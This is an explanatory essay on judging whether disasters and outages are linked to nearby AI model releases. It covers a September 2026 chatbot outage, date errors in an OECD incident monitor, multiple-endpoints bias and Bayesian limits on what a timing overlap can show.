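| Gemini | Unclear | Unclear | None, because Google acknowledged no incident |

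Ticong calculated that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all affected at once for 93 minutes, counting from the start of OpenAI's trouble to the end of Anthropic's. But OpenAI said it had fixed the routing error after 34 minutes, so the three were certainly down together for only those 34 minutes, plus any part of ChatGPT's second period of errors before Claude recovered.

If the services failed independently, even 34 minutes of shared downtime would be unlikely. Notebookcheck quotes the companies' own uptime figures for a 90-day period, 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website. If Grok's was 99.5%, which is a guess, all three would be down together by chance for about three seconds a year, and 34 minutes would be about 600 years' worth. Even if every outage fell within the same 50 working hours each week, it would be about 50 years' worth, so the working week alone is a poor explanation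 for the overlap.

A shared data center could explain two of the three failures. Anthropic agreed in May to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data center in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of a second, larger site there. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI apologized to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them, but Anthropic was probably one of them.

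Anthropic identified the cause within 15 minutes of opening its incident report, according to Pulsetic's copy of its status updates, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Anthropic's public statement didn't name an outside supplier. The companies' records show Claude's errors beginning a few minutes before Grok's, but status pages often give approximate times, so this order doesn't rule out Memphis as the cause.

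If Claude and Grok failed together because of Memphis, only ChatGPT's failure needs to be explained by coincidence. ChatGPT's uptime figure implies about 467 minutes of downtime in 90 days. If a typical outage lasts an hour, the chance of one starting during the 166 minutes when Claude and Grok were both down is about 1%, or 3% if outages happen only in working hours. Such a coincidence is unlikely but not extraordinary. A surge of users from the other two chatbots could also have strained ChatGPT, although OpenAI gave a different explanation.

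CircleID reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the web's traffic, showed no major fault at the time. The three outages may still have shared a dependency that doesn't appear on public status pages. No later finding seems to have established a common cause for all three.

The outages came on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organizations. LMMarketCap dates Astra to 4 September, which would put it after the outages and outside a backward-looking window. The order within the day is less certain, but Semafor reported the launch more than five hours after Grok recovered.

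Astra probably didn't cause the failures. Only a limited group had access to it that day, so demand could hardly have overloaded ChatGPT, and it couldn't have caused an outage in a rival's data center. Preparations for the launch could have introduced OpenAI's routing error, but there is no evidence that they did.

Even without Astra, the outages would have come soon after a release, because Anthropic had released a model on 1 September and Google on 2 September.

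### Errors in the OECD's incident monitor

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. Two of the monitor's entries appear to describe the outages of 3 September. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) gives the day only as "Thursday" and lists Gemini's outage among those confirmed by the companies, although Google had confirmed nothing.

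The other entry, OECD's *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide*, dates the outage to 3 June 2024 and suggests a link to Microsoft's cloud. It lists ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Cursor, the same four services that failed on 3 September 2026, so the date is almost certainly wrong by 822 days.

Someone who checked that wrong date might think it was roughly right. ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity failed together only one day away from it, on Tuesday 4 June 2024, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). But that was a different outage, and it affected a different set of services.

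If an event is recorded with a wrong date, and the error is unrelated to the release calendar, the chance that the recorded date falls within the window after a release equals the coverage. Such errors therefore make real effects look smaller. Suppose 80% of outages truly follow a release within the window and coverage is 59%. If a quarter of the outages have random wrong dates, the observed share falls to about 75%.

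Duplicate entries have the opposite effect and make weak evidence look strong. At 59% coverage, nine or more overlaps in ten independent outages would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If the database lists every outage twice, nine overlaps in ten become 18 in 20, and the calculated probability of at least that many falls to 0.3%. Analysts should therefore merge entries for the same event and check each date against the companies' own status pages before counting overlaps.

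## What changes when the release is picked after the disaster

Coverage gives the right chance of an overlap only if somebody chose the release set and the window before looking at the dates. Someone who suspects AI will more naturally start with the disaster and look for a release close to it. If OpenAI released nothing that week, they can try Google or Alibaba, then coding agents, then a longer window. They will probably report only the pair that matched.

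### Multiple endpoints

Diaconis and Mosteller called this problem "multiple endpoints." In a passage that Carrier reproduces on his blog, they give the example of Julius Caesar, who described a military victory as avenging his father-in-law's grandfather, killed in battle 50 years earlier. If that counts as personal revenge, so would avenging many other relatives, and Caesar must usually have had one to avenge.

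Understanding Uncertainty's *Why coincidences happen*, a page from a Cambridge University program on risk, has a simpler example. Fred meets someone who shares his birthday, a 1 in 365 chance for any one person. But Fred met about 1,000 people that day, so he should have expected nearly three matches, and the chance of none was only about 6%.

For AI releases, the equivalent of the 1,000 people is every release the searcher would have accepted as a match. Which releases count depends on at least four choices: the lab, the type of product, the length of the window, and whether the release may come after the disaster. For example, anyone looking for a release near the chatbot outages of 3 September 2026 could choose from three labs.

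Some of these choices raise the chance of a coincidental match more than others. A 7-day window already includes the day of the disaster, so checking for an OpenAI release on the same day as well covers no extra days. Adding another lab does cover more days, because labs mostly release on different days, and so does allowing releases after the disaster.

On the three-lab calendar for July to October 2026, Anthropic released models on 4% of days, while 84% of days were within six days of a release from one of the three labs. Someone who would have accepted any of those releases, but happens to find one from Anthropic on the day of the disaster, can mistakenly report the chance of a match as 4% when it was 84%.

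### Five chances to find a match

Suppose a searcher is willing to use any of five release sets, such as one lab's chatbots or another's coding agents. Each set covers 25% of days with a 7-day window, and the sets are independent of one another. A disaster misses any one set with probability 75%, so it misses all five with probability 0.75^5, or 24%. Together the five sets cover 76% of days:

Combined coverage = 1 − (1 − coverage of one set)^(number of sets)

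The last column of the table also allows releases up to six days after the disaster, assuming that each set follows a Poisson process.

| Release sets tried | Days covered, 7-day window | Days covered, six days either side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 41% |
| 2 | 44% | 66% |
| 3 | 58% | 80% |
| 5 | 76% | 93% |
| 10 | 94% | Over 99% |

If the searcher reports only the set that matched, readers will think the chance of a match was 25%, when the chance that at least one set would match was 76%.

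Drug trials have the same problem. A trial of a heart drug might count as a success if the drug reduces deaths, reduces hospital admissions or improves quality of life. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing each test, it has about a 10% chance of passing at least one of four tests, and a 22% chance if there are ten, according to *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023).

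How much of the calendar several labs cover together depends on how much their release sets overlap. Two labs that always launched on the same days would cover no more than one, while four sets that each covered 25% of days could cover the whole calendar if they never overlapped. The three big labs each cover 30% of days and would cover 66% together if their releases were independent, but they actually cover 59% because their sets overlap more than independent ones would.

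The Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, works even when the tests are not independent (*Identification multiplicity across study designs*, 2026). To keep the total chance of a match at 25% or less, each of the five sets could cover at most 5% of days. With a 7-day window, that allows only two or three release days a year, far fewer than any of the big labs has.

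Patterns that people could have noticed count as opportunities for a coincidence, even if nobody consciously looked for them. *Lecture 6*, a set of slides by the probability theorist David Aldous, considers three plane crashes within eight days. Chance alone should produce such a cluster about once every six years, but Aldous points out that people could also have noticed other patterns, such as a cluster over a longer period.

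The chess champion Bobby Fischer made a similar mistake when he cited an unusual run of moves as evidence that Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov had fixed their games. *Chess, Chance and Conspiracy* (2007) argues that he overstated the run's significance, and that picking out the most extreme run makes such errors worse. The run was unremarkable under a more realistic model of chance that allowed for the number of legal moves, even without correcting for how it was picked.

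### Three disasters and three releases

Matches for well-known disasters are easy to find. The three in the table were chosen because they match, so they illustrate how a search works but can't show how often matches occur. Investigators found the cause of each disaster.

| Disaster | Release | Release date relative to disaster | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike failure, 19 July 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4o mini | One day before | A faulty update to security software |
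| Blackout in Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3 | One day after | Voltage problems and a cascade of generator disconnections |
| Cloudflare outage, 18 November 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 | Same day | A database change that made a file too large |

**CrowdStrike.** OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), is dated 18 July. CrowdStrike released its faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July, according to its *Technical Details on Today’s Outage* (2024). It was still the evening of 18 July in California, so a searcher could call this a same-day match. CrowdStrike ruled out a cyberattack. Its *Executive Summary* (2024) describes the update as part of regular operations, and in its full analysis the company blamed a "confluence" of problems, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reported.

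GPT-4o mini was one of several releases that could have been picked. *Mini but Mighty* describes it as part of a wave of small models that July, including Mistral NeMo from Mistral and Nvidia.

**The Iberian blackout.** Qwen, Alibaba's model team, dates Qwen3 to 29 April, but TestingCatalog's *Alibaba Cloud debuts 235B-parameter Qwen 3 to challenge US model dominance* shows the announcement on X dated 28 April. Both dates can be right if the release came early on the 29th in China, when it was 6 p.m. or later on the 28th in Spain. In that case, the release can't have caused the blackout, because the first generators in Spain had disconnected more than five hours earlier, at 12:32 p.m., according to Digital Substation. A backward-looking window would still count the date on X as a match, because a calendar date doesn't show which event came first.

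A panel of 49 experts attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generator disconnections, according to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators. Voltages rose quickly and more generators disconnected in a cascade that took about 90 seconds.

Cloudflare's network began to fail at 11:20 UTC on the day Google announced Gemini 3 (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*). OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 shortly before (Abdullahi, *Google Unveils Gemini 3, Its Most Powerful AI Yet*). Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a change in database permissions 15 minutes earlier, which doubled the size of a file. The software that read the file crashed because the file exceeded its size limit.

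The file contained settings for a machine-learning model that Cloudflare uses to detect bots. A searcher could therefore write that a fault in an AI system took down many websites on the day Google launched Gemini 3. That would be roughly accurate but very misleading, because the model was Cloudflare's own and the outage happened because its settings file was too large.

During the outage, Cloudflare's status page also went down by coincidence, even though it runs on separate infrastructure. Some of the engineers took this as a sign that an attacker was targeting both.

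### Picking the disaster too

The three matches come from three different labs, and counting all of them requires a window that runs from the day before the disaster to the day after. If major language models came out at random, at the yearly rates Keenable counted, about 36% of three-day windows in 2024 and 50% in 2025 would contain a release. Three disasters chosen in advance, one in 2024 and two in 2025, would all match about 9% of the time.

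Matches for all three failures are fairly unlikely, but nobody chose these three in advance. Someone who starts with ten famous failures, each with a 45% chance of a match, will find at least three matches about 90% of the time and can then leave out the failures that don't match.

The number of possible disasters can make an even bigger difference. In 1976 three elderly people died within hours of receiving flu vaccinations at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and The New York Times called such a cluster "extremely improbable" as a coincidence. Tow Center's *Arguing From the Odds* quotes the statistician Nate Silver's estimate that the odds against at least three deaths in a day among one clinic's 164 elderly patients were about 480,000 to 1. But about 5,000 clinics were open for 11 days, which gave 55,000 opportunities for such a cluster, so the odds against it happening somewhere were only about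 8 to 1.

### The most an overlap can add

Odds of 8 to 1 against a coincidence don't mean that the vaccine was probably harmful. As the Tow Center says, the real question is whether harm or chance is the more likely explanation. Bayes' theorem shows how much an overlap should change the answer for a release and a disaster:

Odds of a causal link after seeing an overlap = odds before × P(overlap, given a link) ÷ P(overlap, given no link)

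Without a link, the probability of an overlap equals the coverage. A link can raise that probability to 100% at most, so an overlap can multiply the odds of a link by no more than 1 ÷ coverage. The last column below starts from invented odds of 1 to 1,000.

| Release set and window | Coverage | Largest multiplier | 1 to 1,000 becomes at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, same day | 4.3% | 23 | 1 to 43 |
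| New benchmark leaders, 7 days | 22% | 4.5 | 1 to 220 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 7 days | 59% | 1.7 | 1 to 590 |
| Any of the five invented sets, 7 days | 76% | 1.3 | 1 to 760 |
| All tracked developers, 7 days | 100% | 1 | 1 to 1,000 |

The coverage in this calculation must include everything the searcher would have accepted. If the searcher would have used any of the five sets, the limit is 1.3, even though the set that matched would give a limit of 4 on its own.

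In *Coincidences*, Johansen and Osman (2015) give the example of someone who drops a plate and then hears a loud bang outside. On an artillery range, the timing means nothing because loud bangs happen all the time. If the bang came first, it could well have startled the person into dropping the plate.

The psychologists Griffiths and Tenenbaum define a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative explanation, but not strongly enough to make us accept it. A rise in the odds from 1:1,000 to 1:220 fits this definition well.

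The multiplier is usually below the limit, because a causal link doesn't guarantee an overlap. Suppose 80% of the harm from a release comes within the 7-day window. At 59% coverage, another release will fall in the window in 59% of the remaining cases, so 92% of AI-caused disasters would overlap with a release. The multiplier is then 0.92/0.59, or about 1.6. If only 4% of the harm comes within the window, as it would if the harm were spread evenly over 180 days, the multiplier is 1.03.

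Finding no release near a disaster can be much stronger evidence than finding one. In the 80% case, only 8% of the disasters that AI caused would have no release in the window, compared with 41% of the others. The lack of a recent release therefore cuts the odds that AI caused a disaster to about a fifth of what they were. Someone who keeps widening the search until they find a release never gets this evidence.

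Reporting the sets that didn't match also helps. In the example with five sets, chance produces an average of 1.25 matching sets per disaster. Suppose exactly one set matches, all five were equally likely to contain the cause, and a cause would always produce a match. The odds that one of the five contained the cause then fall by 20%. The odds for the matching set quadruple, but it started with only a fifth of the probability, and the other four are ruled out.

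### When there is only one suspect

Other models' releases are irrelevant, however, if investigators have a single candidate that was able to do the damage and had access to the failed system, because the other models couldn't have touched that system. One release with a 7-day window covers only 2% of a year, so an overlap could multiply the odds that the candidate was responsible by as much as 52.

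The Tow Center describes a case with a suspect like this. In the 1860s, Hetty Robinson went to court over the will of her aunt, Sylvia Ann Howland. A signature on a disputed page matched a genuine one in all 30 of its downstrokes. The mathematician Benjamin Peirce calculated that two genuine signatures would match so closely only once in 5^30 times. He wrongly assumed the strokes were independent, but a better calculation still makes a chance match extremely unlikely. The match suggested someone had traced the signature. Robinson was the obvious suspect because she had access to the original documents and stood to gain millions.

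The objection holds only if investigators chose the candidate without looking at its release date. The philosopher Allen Stairs (2007) suggests that anyone who sees an apparent coincidence should first ask whether they already had a hypothesis in mind. If 20 models had access to the system and investigators picked the one released that week, they used the date to choose it. With 20 releases at random times in the year, about 32% of days would fall within a one-week window of at least one release, so the largest multiplier is about 3 instead of 52.

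To avoid picking a release because its date fits the disaster, investigators can use the system's logs to list every model that had access, and only then look up release dates. If they have already seen the dates, they can treat the match as a hypothesis and test it on later failures.

Even with a properly chosen candidate, ability and access usually matter more than timing, and the same formula applies to them. If the model controlled one in every 1,000 comparable systems, finding that it controlled the one that failed could multiply the odds that it caused the failure by up to 1,000. Access is weaker evidence if the model runs half of all such systems. A model with no access can't have caused the failure, whatever its release date.

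Even when a release caused a failure, the fact that the two happened within days of each other may be little evidence of it, as CrowdStrike's faulty update shows. The company sends out updates of this kind several times a day, so every computer failure in the world comes within a day of one. The better evidence was that the computers at risk were those that ran a particular range of software versions and downloaded the update in the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike corrected it.

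Timing was more useful at Cloudflare, where engineers could follow it minute by minute. The system made a new copy of the settings file every five minutes, and the network failed or recovered depending on whether the latest copy was bad or good. At first, that pattern made the engineers suspect an attack. They confirmed the real cause when they restored an old copy of the file and the network recovered.
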